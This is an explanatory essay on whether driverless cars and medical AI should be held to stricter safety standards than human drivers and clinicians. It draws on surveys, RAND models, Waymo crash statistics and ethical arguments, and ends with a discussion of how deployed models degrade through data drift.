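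The same people estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and those who rated their own driving highly demanded more of the driverless car. That is sensible if they are right about themselves, because a very safe driver would be less safe in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Many of them could be partly right, because a few very bad drivers can raise the average accident rate enough that most people do better than it.

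A second national survey, of 896 people, avoided that problem by asking respondents to rank themselves against other drivers. Only half of all drivers can be in the safer half, yet the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of drivers.

People also wanted a driverless car to be safer than a human driver. In the third study, 1,925 online workers said on average that a driverless car would have to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver safer than 68%. Half of them had first read that people tend to overrate themselves. This group ranked their own driving lower (at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd) and asked less of a human driver, but their demands on the driverless car did not detectably change. So people who rate their own driving highly do ask more of machines, but their self-rating is probably not the main reason for those demands.

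Shariff and colleagues suggest that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them. They cite an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If people see a driverless car as a safety device, they may judge its crashes the same way, and promises that it will end most road deaths could make their reaction worse.

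The numbers from these sliders are rough. Respondents could ask for more safety without giving anything up, whereas a real passenger also thinks about the fare and the wait. Some people in the first survey may have mistaken the percentage of accidents avoided for a ranking. In the second, the question gave examples of reduced risk, but respondents had to answer with a ranking. The online workers answered in May 2018, about two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and before anyone could hail a Waymo driverless taxi. The gap between human and machine is better evidence than either figure alone, because the slider was the same for both.

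Not everyone held the machine to a higher standard. In the second survey, 19 people would have ridden in a driverless car that ranked among the worst drivers in the country, while only one person would have accepted a human driver who ranked that low.

### The cost of waiting

If regulators demanded as much as these respondents did, people would die in ordinary cars while engineers perfected the driverless ones. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) puts numbers on this argument, using a model by the researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares two futures:

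| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% safer by 2035 | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Introducing the cars early saves about half a million more lives, even though buyers then take longer to accept them. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

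The initial 10% advantage saves very few of those lives. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer drove 5% of the miles, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. If cars that were 90% safer drove 80% of the miles, they would prevent over 26,000. The argument for starting early therefore depends on how much the cars improve and spread afterwards. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) includes the cars' safety over time among the model's variables, along with how widely they spread, how much more people travel and whether older cars can be upgraded.

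The case for releasing driverless cars early depends on the assumption that they improve faster when many people use them, because they learn from the miles they drive. Wide use supplies more experience, but developers can also learn from a small fleet and from simulation. Waymo's history suggests that developers can build good cars without the public first buying mediocre ones for years. A 2017 study already put the crash rate of Google's test cars, which had people on board to supervise them, 64% below that of human drivers. The more developers can improve a car before general release, the less there is to gain from releasing one that is barely better than average. If a car can get worse after release, releasing it early may bring no benefit at all.

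Safer cars can also lead to more driving. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon imagines human drivers who kill seven people per billion miles and driverless cars that would kill five. If people traveled twice as far because they no longer had to steer, deaths would rise from seven to ten. A car that is 10% safer no longer reduces total deaths once driving increases by about 11%. One that is 82% safer would still reduce them until people traveled more than five times as far, so the extra driving matters mostly for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers.

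Bonnefon also raises the moral objection that, even if total deaths fall, some of the people who die in driverless cars might have survived if they had been driving. He still thinks it acceptable, and even imperative, to use the technology to save lives. A better forecast of total deaths would not settle this dispute, because it is about fairness.

Kalra concedes that a public backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and she thinks the right moment to introduce driverless vehicles probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

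### How many miles it takes to prove safety

A rule that allows cars that are 10% safer than human drivers is of little use if nobody can tell which cars meet that standard. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare per mile that a test fleet could drive for years without one, and that would still be weak evidence that its cars are safer.

Suppose that the human death rate is r per mile. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a probability of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than people, testers need enough miles to bring that probability down to 5%:

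n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

If human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a machine has to drive 250 million miles to prove that it is as safe. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, gives a death rate of 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. The 2025 rate raises the requirement to about 273 million miles, because the safer human driving gets, the more miles it takes to prove that a machine is as good.

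In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation with the 2013 death rate and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Even a much safer car could easily fail such a test, because a single death would spoil the record:

| Car's true death rate, compared with people's | Chance of driving 273 million miles without a death |
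|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| 20% lower | 9% |
| 50% lower | 22% |
| 80% lower | 55% |
| 90% lower | 74% |

After one death, testers would need about 431 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to draw the same conclusion.

Passing would show only that the car is probably no worse than people. Showing that it is better takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a car's death rate really is 20% lower, testers need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 161 million miles. Companies can therefore find out whether their cars injure fewer people long before they can find out whether they kill fewer.

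About half of the Australian dermatologists wanted a diagnostic aid to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, a higher standard than the 79th percentile for cars. But diagnostic AI is easier to test than a self-driving car, because a program that reads X-rays makes errors in several per cent of cases, not once in many millions of miles. If a program's true error rate were a fifth below the Copenhagen limit of 6.8%, testing it on about 1,800 X-rays with agreed answers would give an 80% chance of showing that it met the limit, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A large hospital could collect that many, so a department that wants a strict standard can find out whether a program meets it.

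### What the crash record shows

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and its competitors publish little or none. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared its crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is an American research group that insurers fund. They counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police:

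| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

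The Austin figure is based on two crashes and means almost nothing. The San Francisco result is also uncertain, because with 25 crashes the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 58%. The overall result is much more certain, and Waymo's choice of cities does not explain it. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove its miles gives a human average of 3.84 and a reduction of 67%.

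Waymo's own figures, which now include Atlanta, cover 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had about 180 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

These crashes differ in type from human ones. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though chance could explain this difference. In Waymo's later data, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were down 96%. Front-to-rear injury crashes, whether Waymo's car hit or was hit, were down only 48% and made up almost half of the total. Even a better driverless car has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the car in front.

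The record is much less informative about deaths. The companies reported no fatal crashes to the regulator during the IIHS study, but over 50 million miles on the same kinds of road, human drivers would have been in only about one, with a one-in-three chance of being in none. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable one.

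### Which crashes and which humans

Companies had to report even trivial contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads during the study, or 7.4 per million miles, compared with the human figure of 4.06. To account for this difference in reporting, Teoh and colleagues read the crash descriptions and kept only the 64 that a person would definitely or possibly have reported. With only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 0.5 per million miles.

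Those decisions are subjective, even though two of the three researchers had to agree on each one and the whole team discussed any case where they did not. Airbag deployments provide a useful check because no one has to judge whether the damage was bad enough to report. According to Waymo, crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent.

The benchmark for human drivers varies just as widely. Here are the two sets of figures for injury crashes:

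| Source | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, to December 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages are nearly the same, although the underlying rates differ. Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's total to make the two sides comparable. Waymo kept its minor injuries and instead raised the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. That correction explains about a third of the gap between 1.49 and 3.77. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and busy districts tend to have more crashes.

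The IIHS figure for human drivers in San Francisco covers a wide area that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study, so the 35% reduction in the table may be too low. Waymo has an obvious interest in a high benchmark, but even comparing its own rate of 0.67 with the lower human rate of 1.49 gives a reduction of 55%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries only for Waymo's cars.

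Both comparisons leave out motorways, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers without a driver during the IIHS study. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit, so slower streets may account for part of the advantage. The comparisons also leave out driving in snow, because none of the cities gets much of it.

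About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The injury figures therefore somewhat overstate how well the cars drive, although good driving by an empty car still protects the people in its path. The airbag figures don't have this problem, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

Choosing which people to use as the benchmark is harder. The average, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes driverless cars prevent if they replace a typical mix of drivers. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a driverless taxi needs a comparison with similar drivers, but there is barely any mileage data for them. Waymo describes the closest substitute, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven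 cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The comparison with recent models takes into account their better safety equipment, but it still includes drunk drivers.

### Whether opinion follows the record

Waymo's 68% reduction in crashes is close to the 66% that the median American claimed for their own driving. The slider responses suggest that many people would still refuse to ride. Bonnefon reports that people who rated themselves 70–95% safer than average wanted driverless cars to eliminate around 90% of accidents.

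Opinion can move quickly after a single crash. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The Uber test car killed the pedestrian between those polls. In response to the IIHS results, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the cars on millions of miles of data, not on "a single viral video".

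Driverless cars were still among the public's worries in December 2024, alongside speeding and drunk driving, according to a poll that the road safety campaigner Cathy Chase describes in testimony to Congress. The worry remained despite a good record, as Waymo's cars had by then covered most of the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. The poll came before the 2026 results, so it can't show whether those results changed anyone's mind.

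Riding in a driverless car may reassure people more than statistics do. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon relax and may then trust the car too much. If that is typical, the public's safety demands could be strictest before the cars arrive and loosen as people get used to them.

### An average over many versions

The 82% figure combines every driverless mile since the service began, under many versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles because small groups of them contain too few crashes for reliable comparisons, and it assesses each new version separately before release. But the combined figure can stay high after a recent decline in safety because it includes so many earlier miles with a good record.

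Suppose the rate of injury crashes had doubled in the last 21 million of the 271 million miles. The overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. But there would have been about 28 injury crashes in those 21 million miles instead of the expected 14, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

Outsiders would struggle to make that check. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions themselves. They published their results for 2024 in July 2026. They want companies to report mileage by month and place so that researchers can calculate a current crash rate for each city.

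## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard

Most people ask more of a driverless car than of a human driver, but they could be wrong to. The case for judging both by the same standard is a short argument:

1. What matters about errors is the expected harm, which is the harm each possible error would do, multiplied by its probability and added up.
2. This machine causes less expected harm than the people it would replace.
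3. So rejecting the machine for errors that society accepts in people causes avoidable harm.

Engineers say that a driverless car has a positive risk balance if it is safer than a human-driven one (*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, 2020). In 2017, a German ethics commission decided that licensing automated cars could be justified only if they met this standard. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen agree that the standard is necessary but argue that it is not enough, largely because total harm leaves out things that matter.

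### One fault that harms many people

Suppose that human drivers in a city kill ten people every year. A fleet of identical driverless cars would usually kill nobody, but each year there is a 1% chance of a software fault that kills 800. The fleet's expected toll is eight deaths a year, so it is the better choice if both are held to the same standard, but many people would hesitate to choose it.

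Part of their hesitation is about whether the expected harm includes everything it should. Eight hundred casualties at once would overwhelm the hospitals, and patients with unrelated illnesses would die too, so those deaths should be counted. The harm caused by cars that hit nobody should also be counted. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a group of robotaxis that got stranded after a nearby concert overloaded the mobile network, and they ask what would happen in an earthquake. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, though none definitely led to an injury.

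Some people also think that a death in a disaster is worse than a death on an ordinary day. Anyone who counts it as more than 1.25 times as bad should refuse the fleet in the example, because eight such deaths then outweigh ten ordinary ones. But if engineers halved the fleet's expected deaths to four, the same person should accept it unless they count a disaster death as more than 2.5 times as bad. Correlated errors can therefore justify requiring a machine to outperform people by a wider margin, but not requiring it to never fail.

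Human errors can be correlated too, as when ice covers a motorway. And a company that runs identical cars can try each new software version on a few cars first and withdraw it from every car that has it if something goes wrong, which nobody can do with human drivers.

### Nobody to answer for the harm

Police can question a driver who kills someone, and a court can take away the driver's licence or freedom, but nobody can do this to a program. The user may have been unable to foresee the program's error, and the programmers may have taken reasonable care, so perhaps nobody is answerable. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

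A stricter error limit would not make anyone answerable for the deaths that driverless cars still cause. If a car kills one person in ten years and nobody has to answer for it, the rarity of such deaths does not help that person's family. A law that assigns responsibility before the cars go into use would help, and the German commission wanted manufacturers to bear it. A city could reasonably keep driverless cars out until such a law exists, however safe they are.

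Answerability also raises doubt about which human errors society accepts. If a driver runs a red light and kills a child, a court doesn't excuse the driver for having a good record. Koopman and Widen want a computer driver to meet the same test of ordinary care, however safe its fleet is on average. This standard is stricter than looking only at total harm, but no stricter than the one applied to people.

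### Different victims

Bonnefon's objection that driverless cars would change who dies is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that deaths in a town fall from 100 a year to 60, but 20 of the 60 would have lived under human control:

| Group | Number of people | With human drivers | With driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims either way | 40 | Die | Die |
| People saved | 60 | Die | Live |
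| New victims | 20 | Live | Die |

A town that saves 60 people but loses 20 others who would otherwise have lived saves 40 lives overall. The philosopher Patrick Lin discussed this kind of trade-off in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013), when about 32,000 people a year died on American roads. Lin thinks people would hesitate to save all 32,000 if it meant killing 31,000 others, even though 1,000 fewer would die.

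Lin replies that chance mostly decides who dies on the roads, so the original victims had no better reason to be victims than the new ones, and that no one has a right never to be in an accident. This reply is more convincing from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know what will happen. If a million people live in the town and share the risk equally, each person's yearly risk falls from 100 in a million to 60 in a million. Everyone has reason to welcome the change, including the 20 who will die because of it. In Lin's extreme case, each person's risk falls by only about 3%. Hesitation makes sense there for a different reason: a small mistake in the estimates could wipe out the benefit.

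The reply fails when the risk is not shared equally. Suppose that 10 of the original 100 victims were pedestrians and that all 20 new victims are pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths triple from 10 to 30, while deaths inside cars fall from 90 to 30. A person who always walks has good reason to object. Few people would accept the more extreme case that Koopman imagines in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding driverless car that has run a red light.

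In 2020, a European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Taken literally, this is too strict, because almost any change to the roads makes some group worse off if the categories are narrow enough. The rule would forbid a car that each year saved 1,000 drivers but killed one extra cyclist. Koopman's version is more workable because it forbids only a substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group. This principle about imposing risk on people would apply equally to a higher speed limit for human drivers, so it is not a double standard for machines.

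### Risks that people have not agreed to

Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose to be exposed to driverless cars, but they never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. If driverless cars do lower pedestrians' risk, it is hard to see what pedestrians lose by not being asked.

Consent matters much more when self-driving cars are not yet safer than human drivers. Some people argue for releasing them early because waiting would lead to more deaths in the long run. If the early cars are more dangerous, people on the road today bear the extra risk so that future road users can benefit. Koopman and Widen point out that the Uber test car killed a pedestrian long before the industry had driven enough miles to make a death likely at the human rate. One death is weak evidence of the true rate, but the pedestrian had not consented to the experiment.

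Nobody can ask every pedestrian to consent to driverless cars, so an elected council's approval may be the closest substitute. It therefore matters who gets to decide, and Koopman (2024) lists lobbying to override cities among the industry's actions that damage trust. Hospitals have an easier task because they can ask each patient, and a patient who insists on a human reader mostly puts only themselves at risk.

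### Whether the machine really is safer

The claim that a machine causes less harm than people rests on a measurement, and a small test can make a mediocre program look good by luck. Suppose that human readers get 10% of cases wrong. A hospital wants a test that a program no better than they are would pass at most 5% of the time. If errors are independent, the pass mark depends on the size of the test:

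| Cases in the test | Most errors allowed | Error rate allowed | Gap below the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% | 0.5 points |

Uncertainty about a machine's error rate justifies requiring it to outperform humans by a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. A hospital with only 100 cases has good reason to demand less than half the human error rate, but by 10,000 cases, uncertainty gives it almost no reason to demand more than an equal rate.

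The human benchmark may also be too low because it includes older cars with less safety equipment, as well as drunk drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars with a 10% lower death rate due entirely to automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be safer still with a human driver, so the lower death rate hides the harm the computer driver does. They cite an analysis estimating that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

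The benchmark should also reflect what the machine replaces. If robotaxis mostly take passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, they could increase deaths even if they drive more safely than people. This can make the standard considerably stricter, but the machine still only has to do better than what it actually replaces.

The last doubt is whether the result will hold after approval. Koopman warns that a software update can undo a safety record that took years to establish. People get worse too, but a hospital's radiologists don't all change overnight. That risk justifies requiring a machine to perform somewhat better at approval than the worst performance anyone would tolerate. Demanding perfection at approval would not remove the risk, because a perfect program could also get worse.

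### Reasons to accept a less accurate machine

The debate so far has been about whether machines should be better than people. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that speed and cost can justify using a medical AI that is less accurate than the best clinician reasonably available.

Speed matters in sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, because each hour without treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. An AI called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before doctors would normally see signs of it. Mainz and colleagues give a made-up example with 100 patients:

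| | Clinicians | Faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 80 |
| False positives | 5 | 10 |
| False negatives | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths after a missed diagnosis | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths after a late diagnosis | 10 | 0 |
| All deaths | 15 | 10 |

The AI makes twice as many errors and saves five lives. It would still come out ahead if it missed 14 patients. (Mainz and colleagues say that all 100 patients have sepsis, but then there could be no false positives, so the example works better if only some of them do.)

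The example works only if delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment does little harm. Mainz and colleagues consider antibiotics and fluids very safe for individual patients, which slightly overstates their safety, since some people have serious allergic reactions to antibiotics. Knee osteoarthritis fails the first condition because it develops over years. When both conditions hold, the conclusion follows from the argument for equal standards. The AI has a higher error rate than the clinicians but causes less expected harm, so it meets the same standard when errors are weighted by harm instead of just counted.

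Accepting a slightly less accurate program to save money is more controversial. The program may be so much cheaper that a hospital can do more good by spending the savings elsewhere. Mainz and colleagues imagine a hospital that saves money on diagnosing stomach cancer and spends it on better care for broken ankles. Far more people break an ankle than get stomach cancer, so total health might improve. But many philosophers reject this trade because it puts a few people at risk of death so that many others can gain a little.

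The argument is stronger in the other direction, when a hospital accepts a few more errors on a mild condition to improve the care of a deadly one. The Copenhagen department could defend less accurate readings of knees if its radiologists spent the time saved on cancer patients. It would have to make sure they did, because otherwise the knee patients would have lost accuracy for nothing. The trade-off may not always be necessary. Mainz and colleagues cite a study of diabetic screening in Singapore, in which AI could save about $15 million a year by 2050 with no loss of accuracy.

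### When reluctance is reasonable

People sometimes avoid algorithms for reasons that have little to do with expected harm. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) sort these reasons into reasonable and mistaken ones. Reluctance can be reasonable if people have relevant information that the algorithm does not, or care about something besides accuracy. It is mistaken if it comes from bias or a lack of information.

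In one study they cite, experienced IT support staff overruled an algorithm when they expected its advice to cause trouble elsewhere in the company's systems. That is a good reason if the staff were right. Someone may also accept a lower return to choose their own investments, because making the choice is part of what they value. That second reason applies only to people deciding for themselves, and not to a patient who prefers a doctor's reading to a program's, because the patient is handing over the decision either way.

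Confidence in a human expert is harder to defend, even when some experts deserve it. Sunstein and Gaffe report that an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges in bail decisions, while the best 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. A defendant would be right to prefer one of those judges, but the algorithm is the better choice unless the defendant knows who they are.

Sunstein and Gaffe also list people's harsher reaction to algorithmic errors as one cause of aversion to algorithms. That reaction is reasonable when an error points to a fault that affects many patients, but not when the error is an ordinary mistake already counted in the program's tested error rate.

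### Whether a machine must explain itself

Philosophers have debated double standards mostly in relation to transparency, meaning how well people can find out why a decision was made. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics ask too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. A bank officer who refuses a loan may cite the applicant's income when the real cause was the applicant's untidy appearance, and the officer may not know that appearance was the cause.

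Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of machine decisions to resemble the reasons people give one another. A rejected loan applicant needs to hear that their income was too low, not how the program works internally, just as nobody expects a bank officer to describe what happened in their brain. If regulators insist on seeing a program's inner workings, they may demand more than is useful, and hospitals or banks may have to give up more accurate systems to comply.

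Psychological research partly supports this diagnosis. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions. That mistaken belief is a poor reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

There may be good reasons to hold machines to a stricter standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous. Human thought processes are similar from person to person, change slowly and have a long track record. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so a hidden process could produce a kind of decision that no person would make. It might also discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill denies that greater wariness of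 AI opacity is a double standard, because we should be just as wary of a new kind of human whose mind was equally unfamiliar.

Hill probably overstates how varied AI systems are, since language models from different companies share many mistakes. But Hill's point about unfamiliarity still holds, and it is a problem for the proposal by Zerilli and colleagues. If a machine can give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its decision, hearing more such reasons will not make it safer. Wide testing and access to the design would help more.

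Access to the design also lets engineers change a program in ways that nobody can change a brain. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did this because it was responding to a reading that the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers also needed to know that it relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. It makes sense to require people to look for such weaknesses when they can find them at reasonable cost, even though nobody can inspect a pilot in the same way.

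### Which grounds survive

Several of these grounds justify asking something extra of a machine, but they justify different things:

| Ground for a stricter standard | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| The error rate is uncertain | A margin that shrinks as evidence grows |
| The human benchmark is too low | A comparison with the realistic alternative |
| Performance may decline after approval | A margin, and checks during use |
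| One fault can harm many people | A larger advantage over people, and gradual release |
| Nobody is answerable | A responsible company or person, named in advance |
| The risk moves to a particular group | A limit on how far that group's risk can rise |
| People have not agreed to the risk | Public consent, if the machine is not yet safer |
| The machine's workings are unfamiliar | Wider testing and access to the design |
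| The victims are different people, but everyone's risk falls | Nothing extra |
| People seem easier to understand than machines | Nothing extra |
| Machines should not make mistakes | Nothing extra |

None of the reasons for a stricter standard that hold up depends on the decision-maker being a machine. If a hospital could hire a thousand identical radiologists who might all get worse on the same night, it would have reason to hold them to a stricter standard too. How much stricter would depend on how quickly they could get worse and how soon anyone would notice.

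## What gradual degradation is and what causes it

Degradation is any decline in a deployed system's performance, and much of it starts outside the program. Even a locked program's error rate can rise if the hospital starts sending it harder cases, or if the correct answer for a given image changes.

Some notation helps to separate the causes. Let X be the information that a program receives about a patient, Y the correct answer and f(X) the program's answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of information and correct answer, and it splits into two parts:

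P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of input turns up. P(Y|X) is the probability of each correct answer for a given input. The error rate depends on both:

Error rate = Σ P(x) × P(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. Locking the program fixes f, but it does nothing to fix P(X) or P(Y|X).

### Changes in the data

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies drift by what changes and what stays the same. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), does not. This happens when a program that learned from elderly patients starts serving younger ones. Suppose the program makes errors on 5% of patients over 60 and 20% of younger patients. If 80% of patients are over 60, its overall error rate is 8%. If that share falls to 50%, the overall rate rises to 12.5%,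 although the program is no worse with either age group.

In label shift, the correct answers P(Y) become more or less common, but patients with a given disease look the same as before. An outbreak can cause this. Suppose a program misses 10% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't:

| Patients who have the disease | Error rate | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
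| 1% | 5.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 67% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 82% |

If an outbreak ends and the share of patients with the disease drops from 20% to 1%, the program's error rate falls slightly, but most of its alerts are false. Nurses would find the program much less useful, while a manager who checked only the error rate would see no problem.

In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), changes, so the same information calls for a different answer. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) gives the example of blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. According to the paper's supplement, older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in a variety of conditions. A program trained on the old tests would predict too many heart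 attacks from the new results.

These types overlap in practice. When a disease becomes more common, a patient with given symptoms also becomes more likely to have it, so label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. This can worsen a program's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often the disease occurs. Suppose a program is well calibrated where 10% of patients have sepsis. If the share rises to 20%, the odds of sepsis go up by a factor of 2.25 for every patient, and a patient to whom the program gives a 50% chance has a 69% chance. The program still ranks patients in the right order. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models that predicted kidney injury over nine years, in which the ranking stayed accurate but the calibration got worse. Doctors who use such a model to decide whom to see first may not notice a problem, but those who treat everyone above a fixed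 risk will treat the wrong number of patients.

### Drift that does no harm

Drift doesn't always raise the error rate. If the program in the first example had been equally accurate with older and younger patients, a change in patients' ages would not have affected its error rate. A change towards easier cases would have lowered it.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) give early evidence of how often models decline. They applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather. They trained each model on one year of data, then tested it at various ages and divided its later error by its error when new. Performance declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. But some models stayed accurate for years on data that drifted considerably, including a dataset with a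 downward trend in patient numbers. In one case, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a simpler model remained accurate on the same data.

These were small forecasting models, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about today's language models or AI systems that read X-rays. It is also only the share of models that declined, and doesn't measure how much they declined. In some models, the typical error hardly changed but the errors became more variable, which an average would not show.

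Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes and conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift can't fully explain. This is hard to accept for a model that never changes, because its expected error can change only if P(X) or P(Y|X) does. Something in the data must therefore have changed, even if a chart of the outcomes looked steady. They are still right to warn that measured drift is a poor guide to whether a model is failing.

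### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The best-known medical case of degradation was sudden. The University of Michigan's hospital used a program from Epic, a maker of medical records software, to warn staff when patients might be developing sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned off the alerts because nurses were getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, one of whose authors chaired the hospital committee responsible, attributes the false alerts to drift. The pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis because many patients now had a fever for another reason.

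Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems:

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row comes from having fewer patients. If the hospitals had simply sent home people who never set off alerts, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day need another explanation, and drift is only one possible explanation. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* points out that the patients who filled the wards were sicker than those who had come for planned surgery, so more of them may have needed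 an alert. The figures from Wong and colleagues show that the program became a much heavier burden on staff, but not whether it became less accurate, because they did not measure accuracy.

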